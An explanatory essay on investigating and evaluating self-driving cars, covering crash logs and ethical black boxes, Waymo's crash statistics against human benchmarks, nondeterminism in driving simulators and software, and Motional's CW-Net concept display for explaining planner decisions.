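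Suppose the car had handed control back to a driver just before it hit the cyclist. An engineer would ask why the software did this. A court would also ask what the company had told the driver before the trip, what the display showed during it, whether the warning came in time and whether the driver could have overridden the software. Buiten and colleagues call these "second-order explanations". A log of the planner's scores contains none of this unless it also stores the messages to the driver. The court may also need failure rates for the whole fleet, and it needs all of this in a form non-experts can understand.

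Under English law, negligence depends on conduct even further back. *AI evidence and the future of motor vehicle accident disputes* (Pattinson, Tekkesinoglu and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with the case of a woman who fell ill after drinking ginger beer with a decomposing snail in it. Her claim would have failed if the factory had been spotless and its precautions sound, even though the snail was in her drink. For a car, the equivalent evidence is how the company designed, trained and tested its software. The draft IEEE levels for lawyers cover this evidence. In the nextVac example, they go from certified quality management to an ethical risk assessment, then to processes for ethical governance, and finally to complete audit trails of all three.

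Compensation doesn't always depend on a reconstruction. Pattinson and colleagues describe a 2018 British law under which the insurer pays when an insured car that is driving itself causes an accident, and the injured person doesn't have to prove a case in court. The argument for detailed records is therefore weaker for uncontested claims. It is stronger when the insurer refuses to pay, for instance because it says that the car wasn't driving itself or wasn't at fault. The injured person then has to go to court, where evidence about the car's inner workings may be necessary.

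People also want records for conflicting reasons. Winfield, Winkle and colleagues point out in their paper on robot accidents that in aviation, investigators who look for safety improvements work separately from those who look for blame. Authorities may not use material from the safety investigation to punish anyone, which encourages staff to speak openly. A car's log would be useful to both kinds of investigator, and a manufacturer that expects its log to be used against it in court has a reason to record less.

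### Whether a record can show why

Even if a car must keep records, they may not explain its decisions. The IEEE Standards Association's *How To Make Autonomous Systems More Transparent and Trustworthy* reports that data from simple event data recorders showed investigators of driverless cars what had gone wrong, but not why. Speed and braking data alone can't show why a planner chose one path over another.

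Supporters of the black box reply that it would store internal states as well, but they disagree about how much these would explain. According to *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems*, the sequence of internal states before an accident would let an investigator discover "exactly why" a robot decided wrongly. This claim concerns a robot with a separate module that reasons about ethics. Winfield and Jirotka (2018), in *Ethical governance is essential to building trust in robotics and artificial intelligence*, more cautiously say that the box would greatly help investigators look for the reasons but would not guarantee that they find them. They also consider it more or less impossible to find out why a trained neural network made a decision by examining its internal structure, and suggest that designers could avoid the problem by using other methods.

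The careful version of the argument is right. If a planner chooses by adding up readable costs, the stored costs are the reason for its choice. Temel's simulated warehouse robot goes further and stores links from each decision to the sensor data behind it. The chain was incomplete in only 7 of 500 decision cycles, because of corrupted links or badly timed writes. Traceability was lowest, at 96.4%, when the path was clear and the chains had few links. This is a problem for a case like Molly's, because software that misses a child will log a clear path.

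An engineer can store every number in an end-to-end model and still not understand its decision. The IEEE working group discussed whether such a system would count as transparent. It also discussed whether a log should contain raw data or an explanation, since an explanation that the system generates about itself may introduce errors. Alpamayo's written reasons would fit the level 4 field, but if the text didn't determine the car's path, the log would contain a wrong explanation.

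A log can help investigators work out why something happened even if it doesn't record the reasons. *Robot Accident Investigation* works through an invented case in which Rose, an elderly woman, falls in her kitchen and her care robot doesn't raise the alarm. The log has no record of the fall, but it shows that the robot kept losing its connection to the hub that collects data from sensors around the flat, and that its own sensors were producing errors. The investigators couldn't tell from the log what had caused those errors, but the cleaner mentioned wiping the robot with disinfectant, which had almost certainly damaged the sensors. They then checked each suspected cause by asking whether the outcome would have been different without it. Engineers can ask the same question about a car's software if the log is complete enough for them to run the software again. The sceptic's point is therefore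 a good reason to record more than speed and braking, rather than to do without a recorder.

### Whether a live observer would do instead

Driverless cars need detailed logs partly because experts can't follow the software as it drives and report what it did. In ordinary service, a driverless car usually carries passengers or nobody, and no expert watches its planner. Even an expert on board would miss most of the planner's decisions. In the Uber test car that killed the pedestrian Elaine Herzberg, the safety driver didn't see her until the collision was unavoidable. The ITU report adds that the driver might not have noticed a milder collision at all, which would have made the case much like Molly's even though someone was in the car.

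Witnesses also forget and misread what they see. In the fictional case, Rose remembered nothing after her fall, her neighbour couldn't recall seeing the robot, and a paramedic thought it was wandering aimlessly. Winfield and colleagues also stage mock accidents with real robots and volunteers. In one, described in *A Simulated real-world upper-body Exoskeleton Accident and Investigation* (Winfield, Webb and colleagues, 2024), volunteer investigators interviewed the injured person and witnesses, then weighed their accounts alongside data from the ethical black box. Motional's safety driver was paying attention during a planned test and still gave the wrong reason for the car's stops.

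Even if an expert watched the planner and understood it perfectly, that understanding would exist only in the expert's memory. A court couldn't compare it with the sensor data, and another engineer couldn't check it. If the expert was also the safety driver, they would have an interest in blaming the software. The company could save everything that appeared on the expert's screen, but then it would be keeping a record anyway, and probably an incomplete one. Motional's display, for example, left out the rule-based system that was stopping the car.

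## The case for judging self-driving software by its results

A driving examiner decides whether a learner drives well enough by watching them drive, without needing to know how their brain works. Some people would judge self-driving software the same way. They argue that regulators can tell whether a car is safe without following its planner live or reconstructing its decisions, and that nobody could fully understand the software anyway. Smart Cities Dive quotes Jonathan Adkins, head of the American Governors Highway Safety Association, who wants people to judge the technology by data from millions of miles rather than by a viral video or an isolated incident.

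### What designers can't know in advance

In *The epistemic opacity of autonomous systems and the ethical consequences*, Héder (2020) argues that the engineers who design a self-driving car can't be sure what it will do in a given situation. With no human driver to decide on the spot, they have to settle every decision beforehand, for situations they can only partly foresee. Héder calls this the "design-time knowledge gap". Neural networks that nobody can interpret would be enough to create the gap, but Héder thinks it would remain even without them.

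One reason is that driving software depends on the layers beneath it: an operating system, a computer and the vehicle itself. Engineers can sometimes prove that one layer will stay within certain limits, but the proof assumes that the layers below it work. Héder compares this to a set of DNA molecules that plays tic-tac-toe perfectly but cannot detect when the liquid has become too acidic for them to react properly. A car could likewise drive into conditions where its hardware fails, or where its computer gets hot and recognises less of the scene in time.

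The vehicle's body also affects its safety. Héder imagines two cars that differ only in their paint, one bright yellow and the other pale grey. The grey car has more accidents because pedestrians don't see it as well. An engineer could study the software without finding the cause.

The software also has only statistical information about the world. It can't calculate the exact braking distance on a particular road surface, and its probabilities come from past driving that may not resemble the road ahead. Tesla's training data, for example, overrepresent people who can afford a Tesla and the countries where they live. Other people are unpredictable as well. A pedestrian may jump left just as the car swerves left, and a saboteur may put stickers on a road sign to make the network misclassify it.

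Héder therefore suggests that developers could test cars with people to find out which ones users feel they can predict, instead of describing the design in ever more detail. People often consider others reliable without being able to say exactly what makes them reliable. But a feeling of predictability is weak evidence. Motional's test car stopped for the cyclist every time, so its safety driver would probably have called it predictable, even though the planner was choosing paths into the rider. A stricter test would compare people's predictions with what the car did, but Motional's car might have passed that too.

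Héder's argument is about what designers can know in advance, so it doesn't by itself show that nobody can explain a recorded event. A car's cameras can record which way a pedestrian jumped, even if engineers couldn't have predicted it. Héder also grants that the details of software are "knowable down to the last bit". But some obstacles remain after a crash. Neural networks are still hard to interpret, and the grey car's log wouldn't show that the pedestrian had overlooked the car. Someone would have to compare the crash rates of grey and yellow cars to discover that paint was the problem, which is an argument for using statistics.

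### Waymo's record over 271 million miles

The largest body of such statistics comes from Waymo, whose cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, in and around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. They were involved in 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, 82% fewer than the estimated 3.77 for human drivers. They had about three crashes with a serious injury or a death, where human drivers would have had 58. Nine crashes injured cyclists, compared with an expected 65. The figures include every such crash in which a Waymo hit something or was hit, whoever was at fault.

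The human benchmark is harder to calculate. Waymo starts with police-reported crashes and total mileage in the counties where it operates, for passenger vehicles on roads other than freeways. Since about 32% of injury crashes are not reported to police, it raises the human crash count to make up for them. It also gives more weight to the districts where its own cars drive most, because dense areas have more crashes per mile.

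Finally, Waymo counts crashed vehicles rather than crashes. If two people each drive 100 miles and then hit each other, there has been one crash in 200 miles, but one crashed vehicle for every 100 miles. A company's car that hits someone else's after 100 miles has done as badly as either driver, but a benchmark of one crash per 200 miles would make the human drivers look twice as good.

These choices affect the result. Without the correction for unreported crashes, the human rate would be about 2.6 and the reduction would be 74% instead of 82%. Location matters even more, since Waymo's benchmark is 1.95 injury crashes per million miles in Phoenix and 6.71 in San Francisco.

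### What independent researchers found

Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) made the comparison differently in *Rise of the machines*. They work at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research organisation funded by insurers. During the study period, companies had to report even minor scrapes involving their self-driving cars, so the team read descriptions of 736 crashes and kept the 22% that a reasonable person might have reported to the police. Over about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024, Waymo's cars had 68% fewer such crashes than human drivers (95% confidence interval: 60% to 75%) and 81% fewer injury crashes.

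In the San Francisco area, Teoh and colleagues put the human rate at 1.27 injury crashes per million miles, less than a fifth of Waymo's benchmark. They didn't add unreported crashes, and their area includes Oakland and other places where Waymo wasn't driving. Even against this lower benchmark, Waymo's cars had about 76% fewer injury crashes, although that figure is based on only five crashes. Waymo therefore has an advantage under either benchmark, though its size depends on which one is used.

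Teoh and colleagues also warn that crashing less often than humans doesn't make a car "safe". The human average includes drunk, distracted and aggressive drivers, so a car can beat it and still drive worse than a careful person. Nearly half of the Waymos in the crashes they counted were empty, which left fewer people to injure. They couldn't calculate a rate for any other company because only Waymo publishes its driverless mileage. IIHS president David Harkey, in the institute's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), calls the cars safer than human drivers "on a limited scale" but says that current data collection isn't good enough to monitor a large expansion.

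Other researchers limit their safety claims in similar ways. In the Los Angeles Times' *L.A. now has more driverless cars, involved in more crashes*, Matthew Raifman of UC Berkeley says self-driving cars are probably quite a bit safer than people in most conditions, but only where they are allowed to operate today. William Riggs of the University of San Francisco accepts that the best systems crash less often than human drivers, but says nobody can yet say the same of the whole industry.

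### Why rare failures take so many miles to measure

A crash rate becomes more precise as crashes accumulate, so the rarest kinds of crash take the longest to measure. If a fleet has had N crashes, chance makes its rate uncertain by roughly ±2/√N. Waymo's rate of 0.67 injury crashes per million miles is based on about 182 crashes, so it is uncertain by about 15%. This approximation is too crude for Waymo's three serious crashes, but an exact calculation gives a range from 0.6 to 8.8. Even 8.8 is far below the 58 expected of human drivers, so Waymo's cars clearly do better. Their true rate of serious crashes could still be anywhere from a fifth of the observed rate to nearly three times it.

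To measure serious crashes as precisely as injury crashes, Waymo would need about 182 of them, and so about 60 times as many miles, or 16 billion. Its total stood at 220.6 million miles in March 2026, so it added about 51 million in the following three months. At that pace, 16 billion miles would take about 80 years. (A growing fleet would need less time.)

Deaths are rarer still. The human drivers in the IIHS study were involved in 4,895 fatal crashes over 222 billion miles, or one per 45 million miles. Over Waymo's 271 million miles, drivers like these would be involved in about six. Suppose a company's cars had covered the same distance with two. The chance that cars exactly as dangerous as the human drivers would do at least that well is

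P(2 or fewer) = e⁻⁶ · (1 + 6 + 6²/2) ≈ 0.06

Statisticians usually want this chance to be below 0.05, so two deaths instead of six wouldn't quite convince them. Waymo doesn't yet publish a separate comparison for deaths because it has driven too few miles.

New software makes the problem worse, because each release starts with no miles driven. Suppose an update made Waymo's cars twice as dangerous. Over the next three months, or 51 million miles, injury crashes would rise from about 34 to 68, and the company would notice. The expected number of serious crashes would rise from 0.6 to 1.1, but there would still be a one-in-three chance of having none.

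Developers can get some of this evidence from simulations, without waiting for fatal crashes. Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes of human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and simulated its own software in the drivers' place. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had caused the collision, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. However, such a test covers only situations in which people have crashed, and a neural network may fail in situations where human drivers hardly ever do.

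### What a crash rate leaves out

Someone injured by a Waymo can't learn from an 82% reduction why the car hit them. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* goes through reports on 78 crashes that caused an injury or set off an airbag. In 48 of them, another vehicle hit the Waymo from behind, which fits the company's statistics. The reports don't fully explain some of the other crashes. In Palo Alto, a Waymo turning right stopped in a crosswalk to yield to a cyclist, who was crossing against a red light and rode into its side. It isn't clear why the car stopped there or whether the cyclist would have been unhurt if it had kept moving. The injury rate counts this as one crash, just like a case in which a speeding driver hits a queue of stationary cars.

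Engineers also need to know what to repair, and statistics can help them narrow the search. Waymo's cars had 96% fewer injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections than the human benchmark, but only 48% fewer rear-end injury crashes, so its engineers might start with how the cars brake. But engineers can't determine from the figures whether an unnecessary stop began with a false detection, a bad forecast or the planner. A fault can even go unnoticed because the results are good, as happened with Motional's car.

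A readable planner and a complete log don't show how often a car will injure people. In Geisslinger's simulations, a stricter risk limit raised the average risk, which is a reason to be wary of predicting safety from a planner's settings. A regulator can use a low crash rate to decide whether to approve a fleet, but an engineer can't use it to work out what to repair.

Even the regulator needs more than crash data. In November 2026 California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways after several incidents, including one in which three cars entered a closed construction zone (Los Angeles Times, *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways*, 2026). *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026) contrasts the company's safety record with the state's description of the cars as an "imminent hazard". The two are compatible because Waymo's comparison leaves out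 freeways. Waymo also said that the construction-zone incidents had caused no collisions or injuries, so they wouldn't have raised its crash rate even if freeways were included.

The software behind the figures also changes. Waymo combines data from all its releases since driverless operation began, because splitting the miles would make each rate less certain. Between mid-September and early November 2026, its cars received an update for obeying police officers' hand signals, according to AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet*, so the figures through June describe older software. If updates generally make the cars safer, the old figures understate how well they drive now. Waymo's reported crashes fell from about 57 per million miles in 2023 to fewer than six in 2026, according to the Los Angeles Times, but regulators stopped requiring reports of many minor incidents in June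 2025, which probably explains part of the drop. An average over past releases also can't rule out a new fault in the latest one.

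## Can the same drive be produced twice?

A regulator who distrusts an average over old releases could test the latest release in a situation where an earlier one failed, for example by passing a cyclist too closely. If the car now leaves enough room, the update may not be the reason. Two drives through the same situation can differ because the outside world is never exactly the same twice, because the software may not be deterministic, or because the company may have changed the software since. Someone who sees only the two drives can't tell which of these made the difference.

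Updates are the easiest to deal with, because a company can keep every release and run the old one again. It also has to keep its test tools. *On Determinism of Game Engines used for Simulation-based Autonomous Vehicle Verification* (Chance, Ghobrial and colleagues, 2021) warns that a different version of a simulator can change the results of a test. The outside world is harder to reproduce, so researchers who study repeatability mostly work in simulators, where the same virtual cyclist can start from the same spot every time. If the drives still differ, the cause must be in the software or the computers that run it.

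### Messages that arrive a moment later

Driving software consists of many programs that run at the same time. One publishes the car's position, and another publishes a forecast of where a cyclist will go. The planner reads the newest message of each kind whenever it starts a new plan. There are usually more programs than processor cores, so the operating system switches between them, and exactly when each one runs depends on what else the computer is doing.

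If the newest message about the cyclist arrives a millisecond after the planner starts, the planner uses the previous one. At ten messages a second, the previous message is about a tenth of a second older, and a cyclist riding at 20 km/h covers 56 cm in that time.

ROS 2, a widely used framework for connecting the parts of a robot's software, can behave differently from one run to the next for several reasons, according to *Deterministic Execution of ROS 2 Applications via Lingua Franca* (2026). When several messages arrive at nearly the same time, the order of processing depends on which one a thread picks up first. Coordination between components depends on computation times and network delays. The timers that trigger regular tasks are offset from one another by amounts that depend on start-up delays, so restarting the computer can shift the timing of everything that follows.

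This can happen even when the planner itself is predictable. In *DeFT*, Huai, Chen and colleagues (2026) examined the planners of Apollo and of Autoware, another open-source driving system, and found that both are deterministic. Yet when the team simulated the same Apollo scenarios again, only about 0.5% of the planned trajectories matched the first run exactly. The mismatches came mostly from differences in which messages the planner read. When the team worked out which messages it had probably read in the first run and fed it those, 97% of the trajectories matched.

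### A near tie behind the cyclist

Computers round most results to a fixed number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers can change the total. Suppose the car is behind the cyclist, the van has gone, and the computer keeps three significant digits. The planner chooses the path with the lowest total penalty. Following the cyclist has a penalty of 37.1. Passing has one large penalty of 37.0 and four small ones of 0.04 each, which add up to 37.16 before rounding. The car should therefore follow, by a margin of 0.06.

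| Order of addition | Steps | Cost of passing | Cost of following | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large item first | 37.0 + 0.04 = 37.04, rounded to 37.0, four times over | 37.0 | 37.1 | Pass |
| Small items first | 0.04 + 0.04 + 0.04 + 0.04 = 0.16, then 37.0 + 0.16 = 37.16, rounded to 37.2 | 37.2 | 37.1 | Follow |

(The numbers are invented. Real computers keep about seven digits in the common 32-bit format and about three in a 16-bit format that many neural networks use to save time.)

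Chance and colleagues point out that rounding alone doesn't make software non-deterministic. If the same program adds the same numbers in the same order on the same hardware, it makes the same rounding error every time. But the order can change when a graphics chip splits the addition among many cores, because the chip may combine their partial sums in whatever order the cores finish.

This has no effect on most decisions, because one path scores much better than the others. But a car that plans ten times a second makes 36,000 decisions an hour, and a few of them will be close.

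The two drives separate here. If the car that passes moves left with a sideways acceleration of 1 m/s², after a tenth of a second it is only 5 mm to the left of where it would have been, and the planner might still change its choice. If it doesn't, the gap is 50 cm after one second and two metres after two. The cyclist may hear the car and move to the right, and from then on the cameras record a different scene. Even if every later sum were done in the right order, the planner would have different inputs, so the drives would not come back together.

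### Random samples and time limits

Some software uses random numbers on purpose. Alpamayo starts each trajectory from random noise, and other planners pick candidate paths at random because there are too many to check them all. *Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions* (Valle, Ali and Arrieta, 2026) studies this kind of randomness in software that the manufacturer Orona uses to assign lifts to passengers. The software uses a genetic algorithm, a search method that repeatedly recombines and randomly alters candidate solutions. The building simulator is deterministic, yet the same passengers on the same simulated day can get different lifts.

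A planner's choice of path can also vary because it stops at a time limit and uses the best path it has found so far. Suppose it has 80 milliseconds and checks ten candidates per millisecond, for a total of 800. On a hot day, the processor slows down by a fifth to avoid overheating, so the planner checks only 640. If the best path was candidate number 700, the car now takes a worse one. Other programs competing for the processor can have the same effect. Héder gives a similar example, in which heat causes a computer to recognise less of the scene in time.

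Simulators can have a related fault. *Simulation Nondeterminism and Its Impact on Flaky Tests for Autonomous Driving Systems*, by Osikowicz, McMinn and Shin, describes what happens if a simulator schedules its tasks by real time instead of simulated time. A slow computer might need ten seconds to simulate one second of driving and a fast one only two, so the same task would run at a different point in the drive on each.

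### A thousand runs of the same junction

Chance and colleagues measured how much the paths of simulated road users vary when the same test is repeated. They used CARLA, an open-source driving simulator built on the Unreal game engine. Game engines have to produce smooth pictures quickly, and small differences between repeats of the same event don't matter to players.

The team set up six scenarios at a virtual T-junction and ran each one 1,000 times. The cars and pedestrians followed fixed points 10 cm apart, and the simulation advanced in equal steps of 0.05 seconds. The tests used no self-driving software, so any variation could come only from the simulator, the simple controllers that kept the cars on their paths, and the computer. The team also ran other programs alongside the simulator to load the processor and the graphics chip by up to 95%. They considered a deviation of 1 cm acceptable.

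| Scenario | Largest deviation, all runs | Before any collision and at no more than 75% load |
|---|---|---|
| Two cars, no collision | 3 cm | 0.7 cm |
| Two cars that collide | 31 cm | 0.98 cm |
| Two cars and a pedestrian, no collision | 7 cm | 0.05 cm |
| Two cars and a pedestrian, car hits pedestrian | 59 cm | practically 0 |
| Two pedestrians, with or without a collision | practically 0 | practically 0 |

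These figures are standard deviations from the average path, so single runs could stray further than 59 cm.

Collisions caused the largest differences. A car's path varied widely after it hit something, and in one scenario the path of a second, uninvolved car also varied widely about five seconds later. Computing load was the other main cause. Above 75% load, even the paths of cars that never collided varied by more than the 1 cm limit.

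The team suspected that program scheduling explained much of the effect of load. When they gave the simulator priority over the other programs, the variation at 75% load fell considerably but didn't disappear. Tying the simulator to a single processor core reduced the variation by only 2%. Settings meant to make the game engine more deterministic had no significant effect.

Deviations can also be rare enough to miss. In an early trial, 997 of 1,000 runs were practically identical and three deviated by more than about 10 cm. A tester who stopped after 100 runs would have had about a 74% chance of seeing no such deviation (0.997¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.74), and would then probably have called the simulator deterministic. After ten runs, the chance would have been 97%.

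### Different verdicts on the same test

A difference of a few centimetres between runs matters only if it changes the outcome. Osikowicz and colleagues tested whether outcomes differed in a newer version of CARLA, using TransFuser++, an end-to-end model that drives from a camera, lidar and a speedometer. They ran 220 short scenarios ten times each and counted violations such as collisions and running red lights. The counts differed between runs in 96 scenarios (43.6%). An earlier study by the same team, *Empirically evaluating flaky tests for autonomous driving systems in simulated environments* (2025), found a share of just over 31%.

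In one scenario, another car cuts in front of the self-driving car on a three-lane motorway. In some runs, the other car accelerated before changing lanes and caused a severe collision that ended the drive. In others, it was still behind the self-driving car when it changed lanes, and the self-driving car recovered from a lighter impact and finished the route.

The 43.6% figure needs some care because it counts a scenario as changed even if the car fails every time but collides once in one run and twice in another. That version of CARLA also has a known fault in how it detects collisions, so some of the variation may come from how collisions were counted. The team also found that the similarity between two runs had fallen below 10% after 12 seconds. This is less dramatic than it sounds, because the measure multiplies the similarities of all 480 recorded observations and actions, so an average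 similarity of 99.5% would be enough to produce it (0.995⁴⁸⁰ ≈ 0.09).

The same team also tested MetaDrive, a simpler simulator, and only 3 of 1,000 scenarios gave varying results. That test used different driving software and scenarios, so the two simulators can't be compared directly, but it shows that a simulator can be almost perfectly repeatable. In CARLA, 217 of the 220 scenarios diverged within the first three observations, which suggests that the cause is how the simulator sets up a scene.

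Apollo's results varied between runs too. Huai and colleagues collected 658 simulated scenarios that ended in a collision and ran each nine more times. Each repetition reproduced between 86% and 91% of the collisions, but only 471 (72%) happened every time. In one scenario, Apollo sometimes turned left from the wrong lane and hit a car waiting at a traffic light, but in 16 of 20 runs it stopped behind that car.

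*Evaluating the Impact of Flaky Simulators on Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (Amini, Naseri and Nejati, 2023) likewise found that inconsistent results were common across two simulators and five test setups. Valle and colleagues cite its finding that, in some setups, up to 74% of the tests could pass on one run and fail on another.

The outcome of a drive rebuilt in a simulator can also depend on which simulator is used. In *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing*, Sorokin, Biagiola and Stocco (2025) ran the same lane-keeping software on the same 70-metre road in three simulators. The car stayed in its lane in one and left it in the other two. On average, only 47% of the failures found with a single simulator recurred in the other two. When the team searched for failures with two simulators at once, 70% recurred in the third. This comparison slightly favours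 the pairs, because their failures had to recur in only one other simulator.

Simplified simulators add another source of disagreement because they often give the software the exact positions of other road users instead of making it detect them. A car can pass such a test and fail a detailed one because its lidar picks up a pedestrian too late. *SimFusion* (Sorokin, Dinler and colleagues, 2026) trained a model to predict in which scenarios a simplified and a detailed simulator would agree, and used the slower, detailed one for the other scenarios. This found about twice as many confirmed failures as the detailed simulator alone did in the same time. Engineers can therefore learn when simulators are likely to disagree, but they first have to run a sample of scenarios in both.

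### What engineers can remove, and at what cost

Deliberate randomness is the easiest to control. Software normally computes its "random" numbers from a starting value called a seed, and the same seed gives the same sequence. Engineers can fix the seed for a test or store it during a drive. This barely slows the software, but programs that share one sequence must also draw from it in the same order on each run.

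Engineers can easily replace a time limit with a fixed amount of work. The planner in the example above could always check 640 candidates, whether the processor is hot or cool. On cool days it would skip 160 candidates it had time to check. If the processor became slower than the engineers had allowed for, the plan would be late, and the car would have to treat that as a fault.

Fixing the order of messages adds waiting time. *Achieving Determinism in Adaptive AUTOSAR* (2019) shows this with a brake assistant on a standard software platform for cars. Each message carries a time stamp, and each component waits until no earlier message can still arrive before it processes the next one. The wait has to cover the longest possible computation, the slowest delivery and any difference between clocks. Shorter waits make the brake assistant faster but cause more errors, because some messages arrive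 too late.

Suppose three components run one after another, and each usually takes 20 milliseconds but occasionally takes 50. Without fixed waiting times, the brake signal usually comes after 60 milliseconds, and after 150 at worst. With them, it always comes after 150, so a car at 50 km/h usually travels 1.25 metres further before the signal comes.

Engineers can also fix the order of addition, so that the car behind the cyclist always gets the same total. The cores of the graphics chip must then combine their partial sums in a set sequence, and those that finish early may have to wait. A more drastic solution is to run everything on one core. Chance and colleagues describe a debugging program, rr, that does this to catch intermittent faults. But a large neural network running on one core would be far too slow to drive a car. Even a small slowdown can be too much. Alpamayo needs 99 of its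 100 milliseconds for each pass, so running 2% slower would put it over the limit.

Spare computing capacity also helps make a drive repeatable. Chance and colleagues recommend keeping the load below 75% for their simulator, which means paying for at least a quarter more capacity than is used. Error-correcting memory protects against another rare cause of differences between runs, radiation flipping a single stored bit.

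Recording a planner's inputs can itself make a drive harder to reproduce. When Huai and colleagues tried saving the inputs from within the planner, this added about 50 milliseconds to a planning time of about 220 milliseconds. That delay could change which messages the planner reads next. Recording the messages as they passed between programs avoided the delay.

Valle and colleagues cut failing tests down to the parts needed to produce the failure, and the shortened tests often reproduced it more reliably than the originals. An engineer who wants to reproduce a bad overtaking manoeuvre may therefore do better to start the test a few seconds before it than at the beginning of the trip.

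These measures control only what happens inside the computer. The brake assistant is deterministic only once an image arrives and is time-stamped, because its designers couldn't control when the camera delivered images. Even a fully deterministic car would encounter different cyclists and different light on a second drive, and a shadow could change its decision between two nearly equal options.

### What this means for the three views

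An expert who follows the software live can read costs of 37.0 and 37.1 on a screen whether or not the car would make the same choice again. A decision can therefore be transparent without being repeatable, but an expert who understands why the car passed this time can't assume that it will pass next time. A display that shows how close the decision was would be more useful here than one that shows only the chosen path.

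Reconstruction doesn't depend on repeatability either, provided the car stored what the planner received and computed. But when a drive can't be repeated exactly, a staged repetition can't be treated as proof, as in the case of the child at the crossing. The log also needs more detail than it would for deterministic software. Stored totals would show that passing won by 0.1, but not that the planner reached 37.0 only because it added the large item first. To discover that, an engineer would have to recompute the decision from the recorded inputs and notice that the totals differ.

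If the software is judged by its results, variation between drives doesn't undermine a crash rate, which averages over it, but it does undermine approving a car because it passed a test once. Apollo avoided the waiting car in 16 of 20 runs, so software with that fault would have about an 80% chance of passing a single test and about an 11% chance of passing ten in a row. Osikowicz and colleagues recommend running at least 30 scenarios at least ten times each just to check a simulator's consistency, which takes about 25 hours if each run lasts five minutes. That many runs would expose a fault like Apollo's, but ten runs of any one scenario would probably miss a fault that appears in three runs out of 1,000.

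## Can live explanations help an expert, and are they true to the software?

A rare fault that testers miss may appear on the road. If a safety driver is in the car then, a display that explains the planner's choice might help prevent an accident. But the explanation has to be true, and the driver has to understand it in time.

### Thirty plans in three seconds

Drivers typically need a second or more to brake for something unexpected. In simulator studies, people taking over from an automated car usually need two or three seconds, and longer if they were busy with something else. In three seconds, a planner running ten times a second chooses 30 paths, and a car at 50 km/h covers 42 metres.

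Explanations in words make the timing worse. According to *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought* (2026), a survey of driving models that reason step by step, long verbal reasoning is too slow for real-time driving. Reading also takes time, about three and a half seconds for a 14-word sentence at four words a second.

An engineer who monitors a test from a desk or the passenger seat doesn't have to steer, so they can study the detected objects, forecasts and scores, and ask for another run if something seems odd. A safety driver has to watch the road and can take in little more than a few words or bars on a screen at a glance. A remote operator sees camera images and whatever else the car sends over the mobile network. If the picture arrives 0.3 seconds late, a car at 50 km/h has already moved four metres. Remote operators can therefore help a car that has stopped and can't determine how to continue,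 but they can rarely prevent a collision that is two seconds away.

People also become worse at spotting dangers that rarely occur. In one experiment, people watched short dashcam clips and reported hazards. They missed hazards at more than twice the rate when only 4% of the clips contained one as when half did. Planner faults in a well-developed car are much rarer than that, so a safety driver who has watched a display for weeks without seeing one may well miss the first.

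A display can still be useful if it reveals something that stays true for longer than a tenth of a second. A driver who learns that the planner doesn't account for cyclists can use that knowledge for the rest of the day. Motional's display helped its safety driver this way.

### Concepts between the network and the score

CW-Net (short for Concept-Wrapper Network), which researchers at MIT and Motional developed, produced the values on that display. In the original planner, the network E combined scene and path into numbers without names, and the last layer R scored them. CW-Net puts a classifier C between them, which the team trained to recognise named concepts such as "close to cyclist" and "approaching stopped vehicle". In outline:

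Original planner: rᵢ = R(E(h, τᵢ))

With CW-Net: cᵢ = C(E(h, τᵢ)), then rᵢ = R(cᵢ)

The list cᵢ contains a value between 0 and 1 for each concept. The last layer has to work from these values, and the driver sees them on the screen. CW-Net therefore differs from a second model that explains the planner from outside. *Inside the Brain of a Self-Driving Car* (Tomov, 2026) calls the explanations "causally faithful" because the concepts directly determine what the car does. Tomov, who works at Motional and helped develop CW-Net, contrasts them with natural-language explanations, which people can understand but which may be inaccurate.

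The team trained CW-Net on 130 million examples of driving scenes, each labelled with several concepts, according to MIT News. They also trained it to imitate the existing planner's choices, so that the car would drive as before. Tomov reports a difference in driving performance of less than 1% in a comparison with leading planning algorithms. This suggests that the concept layer has little effect on ordinary driving, but the difference could be larger in rare situations without changing the average much. The team used an earlier, experimental planner with known gaps, so its faults may not occur in Motional's current software.

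The explanation is faithful only if the car drives with the concept layer in place. If a company kept the original planner in control and showed CW-Net's concepts next to it, the concepts would come from a second model that imitates the first. Rudin's objection to separate explanations would then apply.

### The traffic cone

In another test, Motional's car repeatedly stopped near a traffic cone. The safety driver blamed the cone, but the car still stopped after the researchers removed it. CW-Net's display showed "approaching stopped vehicle", although no vehicle was there. Tomov says the planner was "hallucinating" one, based on its training data.

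The display helped the team choose a better next experiment. Without the display, they might have tried other cones or moved this one around. It also helped the driver predict that the car would stop again at the same place.

In the cyclist test, the concept display was more useful than a list of detected objects would have been. The driver mistakenly believed that the planner was responding to the cyclist. The display's low value for "close to cyclist" contradicted that belief, whereas a list would have reinforced it, because the perception system had detected the cyclist.

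In both tests the car did the same thing several times, and the participants had time to think between approaches. Neither test shows what happens when a driver sees a worrying value for the first time at 50 km/h with a cyclist ahead.

### Predicting the car and preventing a crash

According to The Rundown's *MIT’s CW-Net helps people spot flawed reasoning in autonomous cars*, nine Motional experts and 30 nonexperts took part in one of the *Nature* paper's online studies. Another study analysed 99 people's answers and compared CW-Net's concepts with information about the car's speed and steering. The explanations improved people's predictions of what the car would do, including during surprising events in the 99-person study.

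The comparison with speed and steering is sensible because it makes it less likely that people did better just from having something extra to look at. But the participants were at a computer and had nothing to steer, and the recordings came from public roads in Las Vegas, where a person was driving the car. The studies therefore measured whether people could predict the car's behaviour, but couldn't show whether they would have braked in time.

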